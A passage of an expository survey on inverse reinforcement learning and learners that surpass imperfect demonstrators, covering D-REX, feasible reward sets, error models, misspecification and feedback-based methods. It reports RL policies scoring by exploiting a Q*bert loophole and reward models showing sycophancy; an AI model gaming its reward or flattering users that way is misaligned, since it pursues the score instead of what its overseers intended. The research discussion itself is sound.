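| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 | 5,583.5 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.8 | 68.9 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 83.4 | 0 | 247.9 |
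| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 1,013.8 | 17,073.8 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720.0 | 530.0 | 1 | 801.0 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930.0 | 426.5 | 624.0 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. On HalfCheetah it scored 972.9, about five times the best demonstration's 187.7. Its Hopper scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL did better on that task. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by an average of 9.5 points, although the demonstrator usually won.

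The Q*bert score is the most spectacular but tells us the least about the demonstrator's goal. D-REX reached it by exploiting a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. The researchers also trained a program on a reward of 1 for every step, which contains no information from the demonstrations, and it scored 17,074, more than the best demonstration. Programs trained on the same reward also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider and Breakout, so in three of the seven games a program could outscore the demonstrator just by trying to stay alive. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence that D-REX learned something from the demonstrator, because a program can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, and those trained only to survive earned almost no points.

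In Q*bert, T-REX similarly scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800, even though the reward it learned tracked the true score poorly. The policy had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

In the Atari games, D-REX also learned from four recordings of a player doing nothing, which the researchers ranked below all the others. Without this hint, the learner sometimes sat at the start screen and collected a small reward for staying alive. The hint is reasonable for most games, but it would be wrong for a task where the safest action is to wait.

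### Several poor demonstrators with known limits

A ranking shows who did better, but not how far anyone was from the best possible performance. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use that second kind of information. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared limit $L_k$ on their suboptimality gap. The method keeps every reward $r$ that respects all the limits:

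$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le L_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

The rewards that remain form the *feasible reward set*. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can shrink but never grow.

Two commuters, Ana and Ben, show how this can work when neither is close to optimal. Both lose a point per minute and value bread at $b = 8$ points, but the learner doesn't know $b$. Both take a 30-minute road instead of the 20-minute one, which loses them 10 points each. Ana also makes a five-minute stop at the bakery, as she should, so her gap is 10. Ben never stops, which loses him another 3 points, so his gap is 13.

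For an unknown $b$, Ana's gap is $10 + \max(0, 5-b)$ and Ben's is $10 + \max(0, b-5)$. If the declared limits are 10 and 13, then $b$ must be between 5 and 8. The learner can therefore take the 20-minute road and stop for bread, which is the best policy even though it has never seen anyone do this.

The result depends heavily on the limits. If someone adds five points to each limit to be safe, $b$ could be from 0 to 13, and the learner no longer knows whether to stop. If Ben's declared limit is 11, the learner excludes the true value of 8. If Ana's is 9, no value of $b$ fits.

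Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their guarantee assumes that no limit excludes a correct reward. It also requires, for every seriously wrong reward, a demonstrator who meets two conditions. First, under some correct reward, the demonstrator's limit exceeds their actual gap by no more than $\delta$. Second, the truly best policy outperforms the demonstrator by at least as much under the wrong reward as under that correct one. The truly best policy is then within $\delta$ of optimal under every reward that the limits don't exclude.

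The learner itself can still lose more than $\delta$. If Ana's limit is 11 instead of 10, $b = 4$ remains possible. A learner that settled on this value would skip the bakery and lose 3 points under the commuters' true goal.

The feasible set always includes some useless rewards, such as one that values everything equally and so makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a policy known to be bad. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

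In another experiment, a small language model was trained to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32% across the different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

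Kim and colleagues also construct examples in which the older methods keep a constant error even though the data include a demonstrator who is optimal or arbitrarily close to optimal. In the maximum-entropy example, one demonstrator almost always takes the better of two actions, and many others always take the worse one. With enough poor demonstrators, the fitted reward is higher for the worse action.

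The ranking example has one useful action, A, and two useless ones, B and C. One demonstrator always chooses A, two choose A occasionally and B otherwise, and a fourth always chooses C. The ranking places the first three above the fourth but doesn't compare them with one another. Most of the comparisons favour B over C, and the fitted reward is entirely on B. Adding the missing comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two mediocre ones would make the same fit favour A. The example therefore shows a problem with incomplete rankings more than with rankings in general. In both examples, the feasible-set method also receives a small or zero limit for the good demonstrator, which identifies that demonstrator as reliable.

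People rarely know how far a demonstrator is from optimal. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the learner's performance on validation data. But this requires a way to measure performance, and people often use demonstrations because performance is hard to measure.

### Watching a demonstrator improve

If a demonstrator improves with practice, the order of its attempts can serve as a ranking, so nobody has to rank them. Brown and colleagues tested this with T-REX on the simulated robots, ordering the recordings by time instead of by score. On most tasks, the results were similar either way. With the crawling HalfCheetah demonstrations, the learner covered a distance of 51.4, slightly more than with the true ranking.

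Jacq and colleagues make more detailed use of the changes in *Learning from a Learner* (2019). They work within a standard model of improvement, in which the demonstrator favours actions that had high values under its previous policy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how random the demonstrator remains, and $Q_{\text{old}}$ includes a bonus for unpredictability. If the demonstrator follows this rule exactly, two successive policies determine the reward, apart from shaping terms that do not change which policy is best:

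$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) + \beta\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s')\big)\Big] + \text{shaping}$$

The term $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the demonstrator's policy at the next state changed. When the demonstrator stops changing, $D$ is zero and only $\beta \log \pi$ remains, a reward that only encodes a copy of the demonstrator. While the demonstrator is still improving, the changes reveal values that its current behaviour does not yet reflect.

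Jacq and colleagues observed artificial agents that were learning by several methods, and report that an observer can surpass them by optimising the reward recovered from their behaviour. In 2020 Ramponi and colleagues proposed a version for a demonstrator that adjusts its policy in whichever direction raises its return fastest. All these methods must assume that the demonstrator improves as its behaviour changes. If a commuter grew more attached to a bad habit over time, the learner would learn to value the habit.

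### Estimating who is skilled

Large collections of demonstrations often mix skilled and unskilled people without recording which is which. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate the skill levels from the data. They assume that every demonstrator $i$ produces examples from the same good policy a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the time, and from the same bad policy otherwise:

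$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho$ gives the frequency of each combination of state and action. Suppose two drivers contribute equal numbers of examples, and 90% of the first driver's examples are good but only 10% of the second's are. A good example then has a 90% chance of coming from the first driver, so learning to predict who produced an example also helps to predict whether it is good.

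The algorithm starts with random guesses for the demonstrators' skill levels and trains a scoring model to fit them. It then re-estimates each demonstrator's skill as the share of their examples that the model classifies as good, and repeats. If the estimates all come out nearly the same, it starts again. Finally, it trains the learner by reinforcement learning, using the scores as a reward, while correcting the scoring model with further training on the learner's own behaviour.

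The method works only if the demonstrators' skills differ and the data contain some clearly good and some clearly bad examples. Even then, the data cannot determine which group is which, because swapping "good" and "bad" and replacing every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ fits equally well. An expert therefore has to label at least one example.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with six artificial demonstrators whose data mixed examples from a fully trained program and an early version of it. In the harder test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's examples were good. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the learner scored 5,932, while the best demonstrator would score about 2,090, estimated as a weighted average of the two programs' scores. The learner did not beat the fully trained program on any of the four robots. It came fairly close on Ant, where that program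 scored 6,766, but on HalfCheetah it scored 7,335 in the harder test, less than half of the program's 15,948. Human demonstrators would be harder to separate, since people differ in how they do a task well and how they do it badly.

The researchers also gave the algorithm the fraction of the data to treat as good, which they set to the true average. When they raised it from 10% to 20% in the harder Ant test, the score fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

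## Can a learner tell a demonstrator's mistakes from the demonstrator's goals?

Pan and colleagues gave their algorithm a figure for the share of good data. That figure was part of an *error model*, an assumption about how the demonstrators' actions depart from what would best serve the goal. Other methods that beat their demonstrators also need an error model. D-REX assumes that random actions make behaviour worse, and even a majority vote assumes that people's mistakes are more scattered than their good choices. In each case the designers supplied the assumption, because a learner cannot infer it from the recordings alone.

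### Unlimited data and still no goal

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that more recordings would not settle this question. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* because it leaves out every practical difficulty, and he considered it wide open.

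For the commuter, the table would include what they do when the bakery is closed, when they are late, and when someone tells them about the 20-minute road. With this table alone, a learner can predict and mimic the commuter perfectly, but to do better than the commuter, it also needs an error model to decide which entries are mistakes.

Rohin Shah, who later tested ways to learn error models, writes more generally that a learner can outperform the process that generated its data only if it understands how that process makes mistakes. This applies to learners that have only demonstrations, since a learner that can measure its own results has another source of information. The understanding can be very crude, as the success of majority voting in chess shows.

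Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but accuracy is a poor guide to which actions were mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong idea of the plan might predict only 98 correctly, so a learner that selects for accuracy would choose the wrong goal.

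Christiano also doubted that anyone could write a good model of human error by hand. People's imperfections are more than random noise added to rational behaviour, so he expected that describing them all would be about as hard as describing people's behaviour completely.

### Five explanations of one commuter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this claim. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and the *planner* $p$ is whatever turns that reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, ignorance and bad habits. If the person's policy is $\pi$, a pair fits the behaviour when

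$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

All the pairs below fit the commuter, who takes the 30-minute road and always stops for bread. (The table ignores the occasional wrong turn.)

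| Planner | Reward | What a capable learner does with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but doesn't know the fast road | −1 per minute, +8 for bread | Takes the 20-minute road and stops for bread |
| The same, with a fixed habit of stopping | −1 per minute, 0 for bread | Takes the 20-minute road and skips the bakery |
| Ignores the reward and does what the commuter does | 0 for everything | Anything |
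| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for the rest | Copies the commuter |
| The first planner, but pursuing the opposite of its reward | +1 per minute, −8 for bread | Drives around all day and never buys bread |

If the demonstrator is rational, a learner can reduce reward ambiguity by watching them in other surroundings. That doesn't help here, because each pair can reproduce the commuter's whole policy, including what they would do if the bakery closed. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the learner chooses, it loses under some reward function at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

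Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and show that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help identify the demonstrator's goal. Running the planner on the reward in a fitting pair produces the demonstrator's policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. But a planner that ignores its reward needs only that description and a short instruction to follow it, so it is close to the minimum length. Negating the reward and having the planner negate it back gives the same policy and adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

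They also argue that the true explanation is longer than these absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, but the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

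The learner can't answer the bakery question by choosing the simpler explanation either, because one requires a number for the value of bread, the other requires a line about a habit, and neither is clearly shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions* (assumptions about which goals are plausible or what counts as reasonable behaviour). They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The theorem doesn't establish how strong these assumptions have to be, and a fairly weak one can rule out the strangest explanations.

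### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner can find out with weak assumptions. They simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people gave in to nearby temptations, some could only plan a few steps ahead, and others were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Half of the demonstrators also acted with random noise. The researchers used a neural network to model the demonstrators' planning, and fitted both the network and the unknown rewards to 8,000 demonstrations. They then calculated the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it would earn.

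With no assumption except that the demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid, the result was between −4% and 3% of the maximum, about the same as with a random goal, so the impossibility result held in practice. The researchers then trained the network to plan optimally before letting it adjust to the demonstrations, which assumes that people are roughly competent. This raised the average to 85% or 86%, depending on the training method. When they instead revealed the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, so that the network could learn the biases directly, it averaged 89.5%. The same network averaged 67% when the demonstrator was assumed to be perfect and 80% when the demonstrator was assumed to be randomly noisy.

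Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he had expected the known rewards to help much more than they did. The network also planned imprecisely. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the two learning methods recovered 86% to 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision lost more reward than learning the biases gained. That is true for demonstrators who suit the exact calculation, but the calculation averaged only 72% across all the demonstrators. When designers don't know what kind of demonstrator they have, learning the biases looks more worthwhile than the paper's conclusion suggests.

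A learner that assumes the commuter is roughly competent can rule out the goal of driving around all day. It still can't tell whether the bakery stop serves a goal or is a mistake, because a commuter who values the bread and one who wastes five minutes out of habit are both roughly competent.

### Habits, temptations and random noise

Most inverse reinforcement learning, including the maximum-entropy methods, treats mistakes as random slips. Researchers still use a common model of such slips, called *Boltzmann rationality* or noisy rationality. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), for example, uses a Boltzmann model to infer which goal a sequence of actions serves.

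This model treats a reliable habit as a strong desire. The commuter's wrong turns earlier implied that each extra minute lowers the reward by about 0.22 points. If the bread were worthless, the five-minute stop would lower the reward by 1.1 points, and the model would predict a stop on 25% of mornings. The chance of 20 stops in a row would be less than one in a trillion. So the learner will conclude that the commuter values the bread, and its estimate of that value will rise with each further week of daily stops. As Shah explained to Filan, the model's only other explanation is that the person flips a coin each time and it always comes up tails.

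A better error model can reach different conclusions from similar evidence. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value. With $k = 1$, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, slightly more than $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. A person who discounts in this way will plan to wait for the larger sum and then change their mind when the smaller one becomes available.

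Evans and colleagues applied this to a simulated person who walks towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Their program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the person's path. In one test the person chose doughnuts on two trips out of three. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe, because a person who wants doughnuts has little reason to head for the cafe first. A version that allowed only random mistakes inferred that they preferred doughnuts.

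The researchers also showed similar paths to 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe. The participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation when the walker ended up at the doughnut shop, and they thought the walker was avoiding temptation when he or she took a long way round to the cafe. The program's inferences are therefore somewhat like people's, although this doesn't show that either are right about real diners.

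The program needs variation in the commuter's behavior to tell a mistake from a goal. If the commuter sometimes drove a longer way to avoid the bakery, that would suggest the bakery is a temptation, but they stop there every morning. The program can also identify only the errors its designers included, so it can't identify the habit of stopping as an error if they left it out.

Steinhardt and Evans show how a learner's estimates change over time when its model of the demonstrator leaves out a kind of error. They simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random noise was very confident that the person didn't care about the task. When the person finally finished it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A learner that allowed for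 hyperbolic discounting never became confident that the person didn't care.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about their goals than one who never does. A driver who always takes the coast road doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. But if a driver makes more mistakes when less is at stake, a learner can infer the strength of the preference from how often they take another road.

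In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating one's control over events. When the learner knew exactly how the demonstrator was irrational, seven of the eight could, at some settings and with enough data, reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did. In one driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake on the right, so their mistake reveals the preference.

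The same behaviour can mislead a learner that has the wrong model of the demonstrator's errors. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed random noise but the demonstrator had a systematic bias, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming random noise. All these demonstrators were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody can directly access a real person's reward function to check the learner's conclusions.

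### How far a small error spreads

No error model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much a slightly wrong one matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) calls an error model robust to a particular deviation if a learner that uses it still infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean, for instance, that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

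By this standard, any mistake about the *amount* of noise is harmless under the noisy-rationality model. If the commuter is twice as noisy as the learner assumes, the learner infers a reward half the true size in every state, which still ranks every policy correctly.

Mistakes about how far ahead people look are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

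Reward shaping can make very different goals indistinguishable to a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose a reward gives 980 points for reaching a certain junction and takes away 1,000 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.98, the later loss counts as 980, so the two cancel and recordings can't be used to tell whether they are part of the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss counts as 990, so every visit to the junction results in a net loss of 10 points. If both numbers are a thousand times larger, they still cancel at 0.98, but at 0.99 the net loss is 10,000 points per visit. A learner that assumes 0.98 can't rule out any of these rewards, although they are very different goals for someone whose discount factor is 0.99.

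Skalse and Abate also prove that for a wide class of error models, including noisy rationality, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can correspond to a very different reward. This can happen when the person has hardly any preference. A commuter who very slightly wants to be early acts almost exactly like one who very slightly wants to be late, even though their goals are opposites.

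Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too found a worst case, in which a tiny bias produces an error more than half as large as the largest possible one. But to construct it they had to place the bias on exactly the actions that appeared in the recordings, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under milder conditions they prove that

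$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the list of numbers that defines the true reward, and $\hat\theta$ is the learner's estimate. $D$ is the average divergence between the person's actual choices and those the error model predicts, and $c$ measures how strongly behaviour identifies a single reward. Halving $D$ halves the limit on the expected squared error, so a more accurate error model gives a tighter guarantee.

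The proof assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best and, roughly, that making something more rewarding never makes people less inclined to choose it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the second assumption, even though it sounds natural. The limit can also be very loose. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the truth is 0.99, with four possible actions and rewards no larger than 1, their formula for this bias only guarantees that $D$ is below 400. An error model with a divergence that large would be almost useless.

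They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a copier on these flights and used it as the true demonstrator. They then tried error models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the copier itself, and the reward error shrank as the error model got closer to the copier. However, the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, so the test could not include the shaping rewards that cause problems in Skalse and Abate's theorems.

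Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward fails in most real cases. They add that two rewards can be numerically similar and still rank policies in opposite orders. Their theorems, though, allow rewards as strange as the one at the junction, and they accept that a narrower set of candidates might avoid the worst results. The two groups' results are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on how much the designers already know about the goal. If designers can narrow it down to a few sensible candidates without excluding the true one, small errors may have only small effects.

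### How people manage it

People infer each other's goals all the time, which suggests the problem is solvable in practice. Toddlers in Meltzoff's experiments worked out what an adult was trying to do after watching only failed attempts. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation. If so, designers could try to identify these assumptions and build them into a machine.

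People's assumptions don't always agree, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. People are good enough at guessing goals to hold a door or fetch the right tool, but a learner meant to outperform them needs to know which of their considered decisions are mistakes, and people often disagree about that.

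Mistakes are easier to tell from goals in narrow tasks, because these tasks allow fewer kinds of mistake. Christiano accepts that simple error models work for driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly think it will never be realistic to eliminate wrong assumptions from inverse reinforcement learning, except possibly in very narrow domains.

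*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses repeated yes-or-no decisions that a person makes without knowing the outcome. Consider someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. For them, a 20% chance of getting wet is as bad as an 80% chance of carrying an umbrella for nothing, so getting wet must be four times as bad. The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make such trade-offs easier to identify, and that a learner can sometimes recover them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. This works because the learner only has to infer one number, how much worse one mistake is than the other. It wouldn't help a learner that didn't know which considerations mattered to the person.

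Even driving is a narrow task only if the learner knows which routes the driver considered. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that a wrong assumption about the choices available to the demonstrator can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

### Asking people and watching them learn

The obvious way to find out about the bakery is to ask the commuter. If they say they would love to stop going, the learner has evidence that it couldn't get from recordings of their driving. Shah described this approach to Filan using the example of an AI system designing a city, which might read about earlier cities, survey future residents and check its plans with the person in charge. He expected such a system to get much less than a fifth of its information about people's preferences from watching them do the task.

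But answers are also behaviour, and Christiano's imaginary table already contains everything the commuter would say in reply to any question. Questions therefore solve the problem only if the learner also assumes that what people say is a better guide than what they do. This is often reasonable. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette, and most people would take the wish as the better guide to what the smoker wants. It is less clear whether to believe the words or the choices of someone who says they want to read more serious books but always picks thrillers.

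A learner could also try to predict what the commuter would decide with more information and more time to think, instead of modelling each mistake separately. It would then have to know which kinds of reflection to trust, since people can talk themselves into bad ideas.

Changes in behaviour are also evidence. If someone tells the commuter about the 20-minute road and they switch to it, they had probably used the slower road out of ignorance. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which watching someone learn is the only way to discover what they want. A person has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. But a beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably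 likes apples.

Giles and Chan also simulated learners on a small grid with 25 possible rewards. Demonstrators who were still learning revealed more than experienced ones when their choices were fairly noisy, but less when their choices were less noisy. An observer that didn't account for the demonstrator's learning did barely better than the 4% expected from guessing. This approach works best for mistakes that come from ignorance. A bad habit can persist even when the person is well informed, so telling the commuter how long the stop takes may not change what the commuter does.

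### Language models as a source of assumptions

A language model might supply some of the missing assumptions, because its training text includes many explanations of why people do things and complaints about habits they want to break. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it could serve as a *prior*, an estimate of how plausible each combination of goal and mistake is before the learner has watched anyone. It would presumably give very little weight to the possibility that a commuter wants to drive around all day. For the bakery stop, it could only guess from what other people are like.

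*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot system that infers a demonstrator's intention as a short computer program, which can specify subgoals, their order and physical constraints. Such a program can express much richer goals than a list of feature weights can. The system tests each candidate program against a model of a planner with limited rationality, but the designers still have to decide how the planner is limited.

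*From Weights to Words* (2026) is about expressing a preference model's inferences in ordinary language so that people can edit them. If a learner told the commuter "you value bread more than five minutes of your time", the commuter could correct it. The paper notes that two answers to the same question may differ in thousands of ways, and that the standard model treats each difference as an equally plausible reason for preferring one answer. It adds that methods for translating between language and a model's internal representation of preferences remain underdeveloped.

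A prior from a language model also brings that model's biases. Companies already adapt language models into *reward models*, which score answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit biases in values from the language models they are built on. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with answer length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their correction reduces a chosen bias with very little labelled data, but someone must first decide whether a preference for long answers, for example, is a bias or a sign that people want more detail.

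## What does a learner gain from practice and feedback on results?

If someone tells a learner how well each trip went, it does not have to work out which of the commuter's actions were mistakes. It can try different routes and keep the ones that turn out best. The commuter doesn't know about the 20-minute road, but will notice arriving ten minutes early. Shah, who argued that a learner with only demonstrations has to understand its teacher's mistakes, describes learning from feedback as another way to outperform people. Engineers could train a model to evaluate situations as well as a person does, then train a learner to bring about situations that the model rates highly. If people are better at recognising good situations than at creating them, which Shah considers plausible, the learner would outperform them.

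Learning from feedback on results still requires an assumption about human error, but about errors in people's judgements rather than in their actions. If the commuter, out of habit, rates every morning with bread as good, the learner will keep stopping at the bakery.

### When judging is easier than doing

Suppose a person gives good answers to 20% of questions, and so does a learner that copies this person. A judge approves 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. The share of good answers among the approved ones is

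$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%$$

A learner that trained only on approved answers could therefore go from 20% to 69% correct. If the judge's errors are random, a second round would raise this to 95%. But if the judge approves the same wrong answers every time, the second round removes none of them and the learner stays at 69%. If the judge approves half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, the learner stays at 20%.

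When a result is plain to see, judging it is easier than producing it. Anyone who can multiply can check a factorisation, even if they could not have found the factors, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell when a game ends in checkmate. Judging a single chess move is much harder, because it takes about as much skill as choosing one.

Results can also come late or stay hidden. A client may not find out whether a contract is sound until there is a dispute, and a commuter who looks only at the arrival time won't learn that the car drove through a red light.

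Even a clear result carries little information. Losing a chess game doesn't show which of 40 moves caused the loss, so a learner that receives only results needs a great deal of practice, though a teacher can reduce the amount.

### Improving on a teacher when the score is known

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, studied programs that build an answer one decision at a time and receive a score at the end. One of their tasks was parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence depends on which. The teacher was another program, and it could be a poor one. Their algorithm, LOLS, works as follows:

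1. The learner makes the first few decisions itself.
2. The algorithm tries every possible next decision.
3. After each one, either the teacher (with probability $\beta$) or the learner finishes the sentence, and the algorithm records the final loss, where lower is better.
4. The learner trains to favour the decisions that led to lower losses, and the process repeats.

As in DAgger, the learner makes the early decisions so that it trains on situations its own mistakes lead to. The mixture in step 3 helps when the teacher is poor. Suppose the fast road to the office requires two unfamiliar turns in a row. If the commuter always takes over after the first turn, they will drive back to the usual road, and the turn will look like a waste of time. If the learner sometimes finishes the trip instead, and it would already take the second turn, it will discover that the first one is worthwhile.

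Chang and colleagues prove that

$$\beta\,\big[L(\text{learner}) - L(\text{teacher})\big] + (1-\beta)\,G \;\le\; T\delta$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss, $T$ is the number of decisions, and $\delta$ measures how far the learner's choices fall short of the best ones available during training. $G$, which is never negative, is the sum of what the learner could still gain by changing each decision alone.

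Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the right-hand side is 0.01. A learner that only equals its teacher then has $G$ of at most 0.02, so no single change would help it much. A learner whose loss is 0.2 lower than the teacher's has already beaten the teacher, but its $G$ can be as high as 0.22, so it may still have plenty of room to improve. The right-hand side does not always shrink to zero with more data, because the learner trains on a mixture of two kinds of ending.

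The guarantee covers only single changes. Taking the first turn without the second makes the trip longer, so the learner can stay on the 30-minute road and still satisfy the inequality. Even reaching a point where no single change helps can take a number of updates that grows in proportion to $2^T$, which is on the order of a million for 20 two-way decisions.

In the parsing test, Chang and colleagues measured the percentage of words that the learner attached correctly. The learner made the early decisions in all of these runs:

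| Teacher | Teacher always finishes | Mixture (LOLS) | Learner always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Makes arbitrary choices | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The mixture's score fell by only about one point when the teacher went from optimal to arbitrary, compared with 15 points when the learner relied on the teacher. But the training loss was measured against parses that people had made by hand. The learner outdid a bad teaching program because it had these correct answers during training, and the test doesn't show that it parsed better than the people who supplied them.

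### Choosing among several teachers

With several teachers, a learner also has to decide whom to follow. Suppose two neighbours each take 30 minutes to get to the same office. The first takes 10 minutes to reach the bridge and 20 from there to the office, while the second takes 20 minutes to the bridge and 10 from there. A learner that copies one neighbour for the whole trip also takes 30 minutes, but one that measures the times can follow the first neighbour to the bridge and the second after it, and arrive in 20.

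Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, turn this into a general rule. Let $V^k(s)$ be the total reward that teacher $k$ would collect from state $s$ onwards. The learner takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_k V^k(s')\Big]$$

The learner looks one step ahead and assumes that the best teacher for the new situation will take over there. Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every teacher from every starting point. In the example, the first neighbour's road to the bridge scores $-10 - 10 = -20$ and the second neighbour's scores $-20 - 10 = -30$, so the learner chooses correctly.

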